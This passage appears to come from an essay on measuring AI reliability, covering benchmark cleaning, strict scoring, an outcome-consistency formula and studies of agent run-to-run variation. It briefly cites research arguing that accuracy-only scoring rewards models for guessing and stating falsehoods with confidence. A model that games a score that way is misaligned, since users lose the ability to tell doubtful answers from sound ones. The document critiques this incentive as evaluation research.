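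The cleaning removed 26 of the 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, because they were badly written. On another set of math word problems, bad questions or wrong official answers accounted for about three-quarters of the models' apparent mistakes. But the models still made real mistakes on almost every benchmark. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, got two of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions wrong at its highest reasoning setting.

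Strict scoring depends on this kind of cleaning. If ten of the exam's families each contained one prompt with a wrong official answer, a perfect model would score 92.6%, almost the same as Astra. DeepMind could apply the same method by inspecting every prompt that a top model got wrong. The method can miss a bad question if all the models agree with the official answer, but such a question wouldn't lower their scores.

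Platinum benchmarks are better than the exam for showing which kinds of task a model has mastered, because Vendrow and colleagues didn't select questions on the basis of past failures, but the exam repeats each question and so is better at detecting erratic behavior. Kelly and colleagues cite 2026 work by Allcock as one of the few evaluations of consistency over repeated runs.

Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy altogether. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero when the result is a coin toss:

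| Chance of success (p) | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 6% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 |

This measure distinguishes a model that always fails from one that fails half the time, which pass^4 barely does. But it gives a perfect score to a model that can't do the task at all. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones in the researchers' tests. The researchers instead suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to solve a problem.

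Outcome consistency is one of their 12 measures. Others cover how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions and failing tools, how much harm its mistakes do, and whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

The exam's biggest omission is that it doesn't measure whether a model can tell when it may be wrong. A model that gives wrong answers 2% of the time but always warns the user when it does would be far safer than one that is confidently wrong just as often, because a person could check the doubtful answers. Both would get the same score. A model that said it couldn't tell how many mugs were steaming would presumably get no credit, so guessing can only help its score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scoring encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. A benchmark could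 discourage guessing by penalizing a wrong answer more than an admission of doubt.

Some measures don't need an official answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, and compared the tools they used, the order they used them in and the details they entered. The paper proposes one of these comparisons as an inexpensive indicator of reliability. A company could use it on its own work without having the right answers in advance, but the comparison would miss an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

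### Whether the exam predicts how agents fail

Mistakes on the exam's single questions probably have some connection to the failures of agents. An agent that misreads a number on a screen will carry the mistake into its later steps, and models make many perceptual mistakes of this kind on the exam.

The exam's variants also test whether a model does worse when a question is reworded, a weakness that many agents have. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Most still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. A model that fails reworded questions on the exam may well have the same trouble when it works as an agent.

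But agents can also be unreliable in ways that a single reply can't reveal. In the same study, agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but perform them in a different order. Order can be crucial, as when an agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking. The study also found that over two years, reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant ones. If progress on one kind of agent task doesn't carry over to another, progress on questions about pictures of mugs may not carry over to either kind.

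Researchers disagree on how working through many steps affects a model's reliability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* compared agents that could investigate a fault step by step with single-reply diagnosis. With the weaker of the two models tested, the agents solved 10 to 11 percentage points more of the cases at least once and were about as inconsistent as the single reply. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Laban and colleagues, who found that spreading a task over several turns mainly makes models less reliable. So there is no simple way to convert an exam score into a failure rate for agents.

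DeepMind could test the connection directly by giving the 18 models a set of agent tasks several times each and checking whether the exam's main score predicts repeated success better than average accuracy does. Stronger models will probably do better on both the exam and the agent tasks, so a correlation between the two sets of results would not be enough to justify the strict score.
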